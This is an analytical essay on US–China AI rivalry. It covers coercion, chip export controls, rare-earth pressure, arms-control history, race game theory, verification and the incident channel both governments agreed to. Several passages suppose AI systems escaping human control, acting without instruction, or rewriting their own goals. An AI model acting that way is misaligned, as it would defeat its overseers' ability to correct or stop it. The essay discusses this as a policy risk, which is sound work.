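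Giving way may not remove the danger, either. In a game of chicken, both drivers are safe once one swerves, but when one country drops out of an AI race, the other can carry on and still lose control of its AI. Suppose yielding is worth 20, but leaves a 10 per cent chance that the rival's AI causes a disaster worth −300. Yielding is then worth 18 − 30 = −12, and the greatest risk of disaster the side will accept rather than yield rises from 20 per cent to 28. The more reckless a country seems, the less its rival will want to yield, which is the opposite of what brinkmanship is meant to achieve.

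Another difference, which Kluth raises in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, is that AI agents, unlike nuclear weapons, can make choices and act without anyone telling them to, and they may not share the human instinct to avoid catastrophe. Schelling's roulette box also takes the decision away from people, but its owner knows the odds, and the box stops when the rival complies. People may be unable to stop an AI system that has escaped their control, no matter what either government concedes.

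With the payoffs used here, a side would also accept far more risk than most people would if everyone's survival were at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere, and they want the limit for AI to be close to that. For a side that gets 100 by winning and 20 by yielding, the formula gives such a low limit only if the disaster is worth about −27 million. A government that used −300 would be leaving out most of the deaths, including all those outside its borders.

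Better communication could at least make a crisis over sabotage easier to control. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. Common Dreams reports that Trump and Xi Jinping have agreed to set up a communication channel and a dialogue about AI. Leaders could use such a channel to ask about a suspected attack before responding, or to explain what would persuade them to stop.

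## Can cost imposition make competing too expensive?

Cost imposition can make a rival give up if the rival values its goal less than what the pressure would destroy. This seems unlikely to work on China over Taiwan, and probably over advanced AI too. In a long peacetime rivalry, a country can pursue the more modest aim of getting its rival to spend in ways that burden the rival more than the country itself. American chip controls have pushed China into such spending, but the money is also building an industry that could make the controls less effective.

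The two meanings are easy to confuse. In *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, Kenneth Ekman (2014), a US Air Force colonel, recalls comparing two fighter aircraft programmes at the Pentagon. One was clearly better value, but a colleague defended the other because it would "impose costs" on an adversary. Ekman didn't understand the argument and gave in. He later defined peacetime cost imposition as choosing weapons, bases and ways of fighting that make competing a greater hardship for the rival. Unlike wartime cost imposition, this can succeed even if the rival never stops competing.

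### Hurting an enemy until it stops

Heim and colleagues set three conditions for cost imposition in a war, and doubt that the United States could meet them all against China.

The hardest problem is the Goldilocks challenge of finding targets whose loss would hurt China enough to make it back down, but not so much that it escalates. China is unlikely to abandon Taiwan to save its military bases in Africa. It might abandon Taiwan to save its economy, but a blockade that did severe economic damage could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and so provoke the escalation Washington wants to avoid.

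In the earlier model of a rival's decision, the rival would stop at costs of 40, or 100 if it valued its goal twice as much. If it would escalate at 60, the coercer could make it stop without provoking escalation in the first case by imposing costs between 40 and 60. In the second case, the rival would escalate before costs were high enough to make it stop.

The American joint staff found no such range in 1980, when it proposed answering a Soviet invasion of Iran with strikes elsewhere. It concluded that only "major escalation of the conflict" could impose losses on the Soviet Union as large as its gains from occupying Iran. The Soviets never invaded, so we don't know whether a smaller threat would have been enough.

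The pressure also has to work quickly. If nobody fought the invasion directly, China might take Taiwan within weeks or months, probably before a blockade had its full effect. Heavy bombing of power stations and railways would hurt sooner but bring a greater risk of escalation from the start.

Even bombing can take a long time to force a government to give in. NATO began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March 1999 to stop its attacks on ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, and many officials expected President Slobodan Milošević to yield within days. He held out for 78 days, although Yugoslavia was far weaker than the alliance. Heim and colleagues add that Yugoslavia gave in only after its own attempt to pressure NATO had failed. Russia had also stopped backing Milošević by then, and NATO was discussing a ground invasion, so it is hard to say how much the bombing contributed.

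The remaining condition is assurance, which is difficult because leaders at war tend to assume the worst about their enemy's intentions. For instance, if American aircraft hit China's internal security forces, Chinese leaders might conclude that Washington wanted to overthrow them, even if it had promised not to.

### How often do sanctions work?

Economic sanctions are usually less likely than bombing to start a wider war, but researchers disagree about how often they succeed. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Ann Elliott compiled the best-known list of sanctions, covering 115 cases from 1914 to 1990, and counted 40 successes, or 35 per cent.

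Robert Pape, who also wrote the 1996 study of bombing, re-examined those 40 cases in 1997 and accepted only five as successes for sanctions. He thought force had decided 18 of them, the target had made no real concession in eight, and six were ordinary trade disputes. He found the other three too unclear to judge. On his count, sanctions succeeded about 4 per cent of the time. His standard is strict, because sanctions can weaken a government that later gives in to force. But the higher figure probably includes some results that sanctions did not produce.

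Studies of imposed sanctions also miss the threats that worked. Suppose a country threatens 100 others with sanctions. Forty comply at once, and 12 of the remaining 60 comply after sanctions begin. Sanctions succeeded in 20 per cent of the cases where the country imposed them, but threats and sanctions together succeeded in 52 per cent of all 100 cases. The lower figure is the better guide for an official deciding whether to keep sanctions already in force, because the countries that were easiest to persuade have already complied.

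When sanctions fail to change a government's mind, officials may keep them to limit what it can do. Pfaff thought in 2022 that, short of war, the United States could impose few further costs that would make Iran stop using armed groups abroad, but still recommended continuing the pressure to limit Iran's capabilities, while staying open to cooperation. Using pressure this way is much closer to the peacetime meaning of cost imposition, which does not require the rival to comply.

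### Marshall and the long competition

RAND strategist Andrew Marshall developed the peacetime idea in a classified report for the US Air Force in April 1972. The government declassified it in 2010, and a German translation is available as RAND's *Langfristiger Wettbewerb mit den Sowjets* (1972). Marshall saw the arms race with the Soviet Union as a prolonged contest, and he wanted the United States to understand its nature, clarify American goals and become a stronger competitor. He later ran the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, which compares American forces with those of rivals, for more than 40 years.

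The approach drew on ideas from business. *Long-term military competition, past, present, and future* (Shishko, 1979) compares the Defense Department to a firm that must decide what to produce as well as how to produce it cheaply. A firm also has to predict how its competitors will respond, and Marshall looked to Soviet history and institutions for clues about how the Soviet Union would. According to Balzer (2024), Marshall and his RAND colleague Joseph Loftus thought the German invasion had left the Soviet Union predisposed to spend heavily on air defence. The Soviet air defence service was also separate from the rest of the armed forces and unusually powerful, which presumably helped it get money.

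If Marshall and Loftus were right, American bombers could draw the Soviet Union into spending heavily on defences along its very long borders. By about 1980 the country had roughly 2,500 interceptor aircraft and 10,000 anti-aircraft missile launchers. Caspar Weinberger, President Reagan's defence secretary, adopted the wider approach in the 1980s and described it in a 1987 report that Ekman quotes as "aligning enduring American strengths against enduring Soviet weaknesses".

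The Soviet Union spent a great deal on air defence, but it is harder to show how much of this spending the bombers caused. A government that remembered the German invasion would have built many of these defences anyway. The money also bought useful weapons. Soviet missiles shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960 and many American aircraft over North Vietnam, and Russia still exports their successors.

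### Whose burden is heavier?

Suppose a country spends 10 from a budget of 200, and its rival responds by spending 30 from a budget of 150. The first country has used 5 per cent of its budget and the rival 20 per cent, so the rival's burden is four times as heavy.

More generally, if the country spends s from a budget of S, and the rival spends r from a budget of R, the rival's burden divided by the country's own is

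(r / s) × (S / R).

A rich country can therefore gain an advantage even when it spends more than its rival. If it spends 20 from a budget of 400, its burden is 5 per cent. A rival that spends 15 from a budget of 100 has a burden of 15 per cent.

The calculation should include only the spending that the country caused. If the rival in the first example had already planned to spend 20 of its 30, the extra burden is 10 out of 150, or 6.7 per cent. If that extra 10 also buys something worth 5 to the rival, the rival's net burden falls to 3.3 per cent, which is lower than the burden on the country that set out to impose costs.

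Britain's launch of the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906 shows how easily people can misjudge cost imposition. The ship was so advanced that other navies stopped building older designs, and Germany had to enlarge the Kiel Canal to fit ships of the new size. Some historians count this as a victory for cost imposition, but Ekman points out that Britain retired 150 ships during the same naval reforms and paid up to 30 per cent more for each new battleship. At least one assessment found that Britain and Germany devoted equivalent resources to modernising their navies. Germany may still have found this harder because it also had to pay for a very large army, but that is a weaker claim than calling the ship a victory for cost imposition. Ekman also complains that histories of cost imposition tend to record only successes and often leave it unclear whether anyone planned them.

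### Did Star Wars strain the Soviet economy?

In March 1983 Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on defences against nuclear missiles that critics called Star Wars. The United States never built the full system, but a popular account holds that the Soviet Union damaged its economy trying to keep up. Window on Eurasia (2013) similarly argues that a Soviet version would have been enormously expensive and would have required changes that undermined the dictatorship. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, always felt that the programme played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*.

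Soviet documents give the popular account only limited support. Podvig (2013) reports that the Soviet defence industry welcomed SDI because it could use the American programme to revive its own similar projects. The government approved a massive programme in July 1985, which fits the theory of cost imposition. But Podvig, as quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2013), says that this work wound down long before Soviet leaders understood how expensive missile defence would be. When Mikhail Gorbachev met Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, the cost of the arms race was far down the Soviet leadership's list of concerns. Podvig (2017), in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, also concludes that SDI was not decisive in advancing arms control.

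The Soviet Union did not have to copy SDI. Some of Gorbachev's scientific advisers favoured an "asymmetric response", meaning cheaper ways to get missiles past a shield. Ekman thinks the Soviet Union simply acquiesced, saving the money it would have spent on matching the American programme.

Military spending as a whole hurt the Soviet economy, so the long arms race may have helped weaken the country. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) probably contributed little to this. The United States had spent about $30 billion on SDI by 1993, which may well be more than the program led the Soviet Union to spend.

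### Cheap weapons against expensive ones

AI could make some weapons much cheaper to use than to stop. A drone that can recognise its own target needs neither a skilled pilot nor a radio link that the enemy can jam. In its 2026 study, RAND predicted a shift towards large numbers of cheap weapons but still expected expensive ones to have important roles, according to Homeland Security Newswire.

A Shahed, an Iranian-designed attack drone, costs roughly $35,000, while an interceptor for the American Patriot air defence system costs about $4 million. If a defender fired one Patriot at each of 100 drones, it would spend $400 million to stop an attack that cost $3.5 million. But an interceptor can still be worth its price if it saves a power station or a hospital. A defender can also find cheaper ways to shoot down drones, as Ukraine has with interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars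 each. Using two $5,000 interceptor drones against each of the 100 Shaheds would cost $1 million, less than the attacker spent.

American officers worry that China has the advantage in this contest. Ekman reports that in 2013 the commander of the US Air Force in the Pacific said it was "losing the cost imposition fight" in missile defence. Air University's *Cost Imposition in Strategic Competition and PRC Views of U.S. Systems* collects ideas for doing better. One officer proposes cheap decoy ships and drones that imitate an aircraft carrier's signals, so that China wastes its best missiles on them. Another would replace a few expensive satellites with many cheap ones, which would cost China more to attack than it gained. The Air Force wants to start from what Chinese officers fear, since fear drives their spending, which is Marshall's method applied to American aircraft carriers instead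 of bombers.

If better AI let China tell decoys from carriers in its sensor data, the United States would have to make the decoys more realistic and probably more expensive.

### Rare earths as counter-pressure

China can also impose costs on the United States. It mines most of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and refines more than 90 per cent of them, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Manufacturers use some of these metals in the powerful magnets inside electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

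In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and weapons but are not rare earths. Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many people saw the ban as retaliation for American chip controls. In April 2025, during a dispute over tariffs, China began to require licences for seven rare earths. It announced much broader controls that October, then suspended them for a year after President Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* reports that Beijing has extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The April 2025 licensing rules still apply.

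These controls meet Heim and colleagues' conditions better than a blockade of China would. They hurt important industries without threatening the American government's survival, and they work fast. In May 2025 Ford closed a Chicago factory for a week because it could not get enough magnets. China can also provide some assurance by suspending the controls, although a pause of only two months leaves the threat in place.

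It is less clear that the pressure has changed American policy. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, predicts that fear of retaliation will help keep Washington from committing fully to strict technology controls. Yet the Commerce Department restricted China's use of rented chips in November, with less than two months left in the truce. A week later, Beijing extended its pause of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony. Both governments seem to be holding back some of their pressure, perhaps because each expects the other to retaliate.

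China's rare-earth controls also give the United States a reason to build its own industry. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy a stake in MP Materials, an American rare-earth company, and guaranteed it a minimum price. If the United States eventually makes enough of its own rare-earth magnets, China will lose both customers and a way to apply pressure.

### China's bill for replacing foreign chips

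China has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on making its own chips and is still about a decade behind the West, according to Tom's Hardware. For now, it is paying to replace foreign chipmaking tools while buying more of them. Between 2020 and 2025, it imported more than $42 billion of these tools from Japan and about $35 billion from the Netherlands. Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026) reports that total imports reached a record in 2025.

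American controls caused only part of this spending. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* points out that in September 2015 a Chinese industrial plan already aimed to replace most imports in key industries by 2025. This was more than two years before the American restrictions on the Chinese telecommunications company ZTE, which CSIS treats as the start of the current controls. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* still finds that the later controls clearly sped up the effort. American Affairs (2026) similarly describes companies, ministries and local governments working together to advance the whole sector on a compressed timetable. Washington therefore imposed the cost of moving faster, plus the cost of any projects China would otherwise have left out.

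The cost of replacing foreign chips is also small for China as a whole and will not bankrupt it. If China had spent $300 billion over ten years, that would average $30 billion a year, or about 0.15 per cent of an economy worth nearly $20 trillion. The Soviet Union, by comparison, may have spent 15 per cent of its economy on its armed forces.

The added costs may strain individual companies more. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, according to congressional testimony by Chan. Worse chips use up more of a limited budget. Investors also reacted to the November rule. Hong Kong's main index of technology shares fell 13 per cent in two weeks, according to Mint's *US officials keen to squeeze China's AI dreams should exercise caution*.

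The controls also cost the United States money. American chip companies lose sales in China, and the government must pay for enforcement. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in 2025 after Washington halted sales of the company's H20 chip to China.

### Does forced spending build an industry?

Whether the spending weakens China depends on what it buys. Suppose a country spends 30 a year for five years to replace imports. If the effort fails, the country has lost 150 and still needs the imports. If it succeeds and the new industry then brings in 25 a year, the country recovers the money in six years and comes out ahead after that. In that case, a rival that forced the spending would have gained an advantage for about a decade but helped to create a stronger competitor.

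China's results vary by type of equipment. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese companies gained eight percentage points of market share in machines that polish chips and eight in machines that etch them. China's spending is building an etching-machine industry, but it has so far achieved much less in lithography, the printing of circuits onto silicon, which remained a critical constraint.

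Marshall's reasoning would favour restricting the equipment that China finds hardest to replace, which the United States and its allies do only in part. China imported about 90 immersion lithography machines, an older type than ASML's most advanced, in each of 2024 and 2025. That was nearly two-thirds of ASML's exports of these machines, according to ChinaTalk's *The Lithography Lever*. Nick Brown, the researcher it interviews, wants to stop the sales because at this rate China could approach or match American production of AI chips within a decade. A ban would make China's spending less productive for a while, but it would also give Chinese toolmakers their best customers yet, because Chinese chipmakers would have no other suppliers.

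The same problem affects rented chips. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *The Jensen Huang Panic* argues that letting Chinese developers rent American chips abroad drew business away from China's own factories. If so, the November rule will send some of that business back.

Rhodium estimates how much difference this could make by comparing installed computing power in the United States with the amount available to Chinese firms in 2030, under looser and stricter American controls.

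| American policy | Ratio if China's chip production grows slowly | Ratio if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict controls | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Strict controls leave the United States further ahead in either column. But if the controls themselves cause China's fast growth, and it would have grown slowly without them, the ratio in 2030 would be 5 to 1 under either strict or looser controls, and the United States would have gained nothing by then. The controls probably add less to China's growth than that, since Beijing wanted its own chips anyway and money alone may not solve the lithography problem.

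Even in that case, the United States would have had a larger advantage in the meantime. Rhodium expects strict controls to raise the 2027 ratio from 6:1 to 12:1. *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner 2026) similarly argues that controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining them with investment in American innovation.

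How much the delay is worth depends on when the most important advances in AI arrive. Rhodium describes Anthropic and many supporters of controls as believing that the United States has limited time to use its lead in computing power, because AI may soon build its own successors. On that view, a wide gap in 2027 could matter more than a stronger Chinese chip industry in 2030. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, and others expect more ordinary progress. If they are right, the United States may be giving up sales in China for an advantage that lasts a few years, after which it would face a more capable competitor.

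## Can cooperation count as winning?

Cooperation can count as winning when a side gets what it wanted and its rival also prefers the deal to further competition. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in 1972 by agreeing to limit missile defences, although they kept competing over how many warheads each missile could carry. On AI, the United States and China have agreed to talk, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep people involved in military decisions, but neither has agreed to limit how fast it develops the technology.

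### Arms control between enemies

In *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin argued for arms control, which they defined as any military cooperation between potential enemies that makes war less likely, less destructive or less expensive to prepare for. Two hostile countries could cooperate if both wanted to avoid a war that neither intended. They could do so through informal understandings as well as treaties, and they didn't always have to reduce their weapons. Missiles hidden in submarines, for example, can make both sides safer, because a country whose missiles would survive a surprise attack has less reason to fire first.

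By the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were both working on defences against nuclear missiles. Each feared that the other's defences would weaken its ability to retaliate, and could respond by building more missiles to get through. In May 1972 they signed a treaty that limited each country to two defensive sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A separate five-year agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles and limited those on submarines.

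Both governments could reasonably call this a success. The United States stopped a rapid increase in Soviet launchers, and the Soviet Union avoided competing in missile defence against a richer country with better electronics.

Each country could check the limits by satellite because missile silos and large radars are hard to hide, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately conceal weapons from them. In 1983 the United States spotted a huge radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty prohibited it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989, before the radar began operating.

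A satellite could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, and the 1972 agreements didn't limit warheads. The United States was already replacing missiles that carried one warhead with missiles that carried three. Doing this in 550 silos added 1,100 warheads without any new launchers. The Soviet Union followed a few years later, and by 1980 both countries had far more long-range warheads than when they signed.

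### Two games

Whether rivals can agree to hold back depends on what each would gain by cheating. Suppose two countries each choose between restraint and racing. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A country that holds back while its rival races gets 0. The table shows two possible values for racing alone.

| What the rival does | Hold back | Race, if racing alone pays 5 | Race, if racing alone pays 3 |
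|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Races | 0 | 2 | 2 |

If a country gets 5 by racing alone, racing is better whatever its rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2, although both would have preferred 4.

If racing alone pays 3, a country does best by holding back when its rival holds back and racing when its rival races. This is a trust dilemma. A country that puts the chance of its rival's restraint at p should hold back when

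4p > 3p + 2(1 − p),

which means that p has to be more than two-thirds. At 60 per cent confidence, racing is worth 2.6 and restraint 2.4. At 70 per cent, restraint is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7.

Inspections help in a trust dilemma because a country that learns its rival is holding back has no reason to cheat. In a prisoner's dilemma, that country would be tempted to cheat, so inspections help only if someone will punish cheating.

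### What drives the models of an AI race?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) uses a RAND model that can produce either game. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and gets a payoff of A, while the other gets a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both payoffs fall by c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war or losing control of the AI.

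When its rival holds back, a country that accelerates gains

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

from its better chance of being first, and loses c. If A = 100, B = 40 and x = 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 60 = 12. With c = 8, accelerating is worth it and the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 20, each would rather hold back if the other does. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, and it has the same structure as the trust dilemma.

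The confidence a country needs in its rival is the gain divided by the cost, c. With a gain of 12, it needs 60 per cent confidence when c = 20 but only 10 per cent when c = 120. Leaders therefore need less trust in each other when they fear a reckless race more.

This result relies on the assumption that one reckless country creates the whole danger. If the rival is already accelerating, a country can't make itself any safer by holding back, so it may as well accelerate too. But a second racer might add to the danger, for instance by doubling the number of systems that could escape control. If the added danger meant a loss of 15, a country would do better to hold back even against a rival that raced, since racing would gain it only 12. Abraham and colleagues suggest extending the model this way.

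They also consider a race that lasts many rounds. In each round, there is some chance that nobody develops AGI, and both countries earn a return from ordinary AI progress instead. Suppose each country must pick one pace and keep to it. With a gain of 12, a cost of 8, and a 90 per cent chance of no AGI in each round, mutual restraint is stable if the slower pace earns at least 0.44 more per round than accelerating alone. If that chance falls to 50 per cent, the slower pace has to earn at least 4 more. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. It may be hard already, because companies with better models can usually sell more, so the slower pace may well earn less.

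Countries that can change their pace can also each promise to hold back for as long as the other does, and threaten to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. This threat can sustain a deal if AGI is still likely to be many rounds away, both countries do better by holding back together than by racing together, and each notices when the other cheats.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Their economies would grow fastest if they cooperated, but sabotage is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, each of which makes the competition worse. Repetition may fail to help because a country that has suffered a crippling attack can't punish the attacker in the next round. Conditions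 for cooperation appear only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AI to more countries.

Katzke and Futerman, who consider a race to superintelligence self-defeating, argue that the danger is already large enough to make the race a trust dilemma. In their example, a country gets 10 if both sides show restraint, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it alone shows restraint. Their table prints each pair of payoffs in an unusual order, and this is the reading that fits their argument. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

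These researchers mostly agree about the logic but differ about how the danger compares with the prize. Leaders' beliefs about that comparison matter more than the true risk for predicting what governments will do, and at present those beliefs look closer to a prisoner's dilemma. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails 'very successful' China talks on AI, trade*. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a Chinese government advisory committee on AI, rejected calls to slow down, saying "Development is paramount". He did support restrictions on systems that could rewrite their own goals, so he may see serious danger in that kind of AI but not in fast progress generally.

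### Can anyone verify restraint?

Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals recognising a shared danger and holding back. It is better evidence for their other conclusion, that such deals need verification. The Soviet Union signed the convention in 1972, the same year as the missile agreements, but the convention had no system of inspections. The Soviet government secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and Russia admitted this only in 1992.

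Inspections don't have to be perfect, however. Suppose that Washington thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that China is keeping to a deal, and that inspectors would find a secret project 70 per cent of the time. If they find nothing, Washington's confidence should rise to

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 77 per cent.

That is enough for restraint in the trust dilemma above, which required two-thirds confidence. If inspectors could find only 40 per cent of secret projects, confidence would rise to about 63 per cent, and Washington should still race.

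Better inspections can create a different problem by revealing military secrets. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think this is the main reason arms control is so rare. A country has to show enough to prove it is complying, but not so much that its rival learns how to attack it. Doing both is easiest when the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one and is not spread throughout the economy.

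Most AI fails both tests, and Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty covering all of it to work. They are more hopeful about a treaty on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need enormous data centres that satellites could detect. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and controls built into chips could provide further checks.

Their argument has become harder to apply since 2024. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell their models to the public, and the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Satellite images can't show which it is doing. Developers also need less and less computing power to get the same result. If efficiency triples each year, an agreement's limit of 90,000 chips per training run would have to fall to 30,000 after one year and 10,000 after two to block the same abilities. Training runs that small are also easier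 to hide. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that efficiency gains, or training spread across several sites, could make verification more difficult.

### Promising not to use an advantage

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a promise by the United States not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if AI gave it the power to do so. The promise is meant to make a rival less likely to start a war to stop American AI, and it wouldn't require the United States to slow down. Unlike the mutual restraint that Mazarr proposes, this commitment could come from the United States alone.

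Patell and Guest see two reasons why China might not believe an American promise not to use an advantage. First, AI could change the balance of power so much that the old penalties for breaking a promise no longer matter. Losing $100 billion would deter few governments if AI had made their country several times richer. Second, a later president might want to use the advantage, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary.

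The commitment may not have to be completely convincing. Suppose China thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 40 per cent chance that it would then use it to destroy the Chinese state. The overall risk of destruction is 10 per cent. If American promises cut the 40 per cent to 20, the overall risk would fall to 5 per cent, which might be low enough for China not to attack.

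Some of the measures Patell and Guest list are more concrete than a speech. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules its AI systems follow, or use hardware that prevents those systems from having certain abilities. The strongest measures would make an attack on another country very difficult or impossible. Rules in software are weaker because the United States can rewrite them, and China would need a way to check that the systems follow them.

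### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed at their Beijing summit in May 2026 that their governments should hold talks on AI, China's foreign ministry confirmed (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they established a regular dialogue and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' descriptions, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence".

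The talks could start with dangers neither government wants. Bessent has mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A document from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that a government could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation.

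A warning channel might prevent that mistake. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese computers by accident, Washington could tell Beijing at once and help stop them. But a government that had ordered such an attack might also call it an accident, so the channel would work better if the two countries agreed beforehand on what evidence to share, such as records of what the agents did.

The United States and China don't seem to have worked out the details of their AI alert channel. In mid-November, it still wasn't clear from public statements who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent expected the governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Taiwan's *United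 Daily News* gave 27 November as the date of the next round, but the status of both the dialogue and the channel was still unclear in early December, according to Free Press Journal. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI strategy, wants the two countries to agree on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report.

Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen on 19 November that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent announced the agreement in a television interview, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), but it didn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to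 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi had already agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, credits years of quiet meetings between experts from both countries, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). The agreement needed relatively little trust, because each leader has good reason to keep a machine from starting a nuclear war whatever the other does.

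Restraint is harder with ordinary weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide and act faster than their adversaries. A drone unit that waits for a person to approve each attack could lose to one that doesn't. Each country therefore has a reason to cheat, and an inspector examining a drone might not be able to tell whether its software waits for approval.

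### The case against a deal

Many sceptics fear that cooperation would cost the United States its lead. HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026) reports that Trump agreed to the incident channel in September but said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The political scientist Sarah Kreps goes further in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), arguing that developing AGI faster could make relations between the powers more stable.

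The United States has conceded little for the talks. American officials kept export controls off the agenda in September, and the Commerce Department restricted China's use of rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Former officials quoted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) argue that Washington gains from talking because it learns about China's advances and weaknesses. China presumably learns something too, but the country with less reliable information about its rival has more to gain.

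A limit on development would be a much larger concession. If the United States slowed down and China secretly didn't, the United States could lose a lead of a few months before anyone noticed. Supporters of a deal could reduce this risk by starting with a short pause or by limiting only the most dangerous kinds of research, but they can't remove it without better verification. The sceptics' argument is therefore strong against an unverified limit and fairly weak against an incident channel, which is useful even if the countries keep racing.

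Patell and Guest answer the related complaint that reassuring an adversary is an undue concession. They argue that the United States would make such promises for its own benefit, because even a war it won would do it extreme harm. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations stable rather than to improve its chances of winning a nuclear war.

### Does a lead help or hinder a bargain?

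A country that is well ahead can slow down without losing its lead, and it has more to offer. But it may see no reason to give up its advantage. In 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs banned first. The two countries never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

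The United States also led in missiles with several warheads when it negotiated the 1972 limits with the Soviet Union, but the two countries failed to restrict them. Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, so by the late 1970s American officials feared that a surprise Soviet attack could destroy most American land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what missiles with several warheads would mean. The United States might have done better to trade its lead for a limit while it was still ahead, although a limit on warheads would have been hard to verify by satellite.

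The RAND model treats the two countries as equals, but a small change shows how a lead could give them different incentives. Suppose A is still 100 and B is still 40, but the leader has a 90 per cent chance of getting AGI first if both hold back. By accelerating alone, the leader can raise its chance to at most 100 per cent, a gain of 0.1 × 60 = 6. The follower might raise its chance from 10 to 40 per cent, a gain of 0.3 × 60 = 18. If the harm from a reckless race is 15, the leader prefers mutual restraint and the follower prefers to cheat.

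The leader can change this by sharing the benefits of AGI. If coming second were worth 70 instead of 40, the follower would gain only 0.3 × 30 = 9 by accelerating, so it would hold back too. A lead makes such an offer possible, but the follower has to believe that the leader will still share once it has won.

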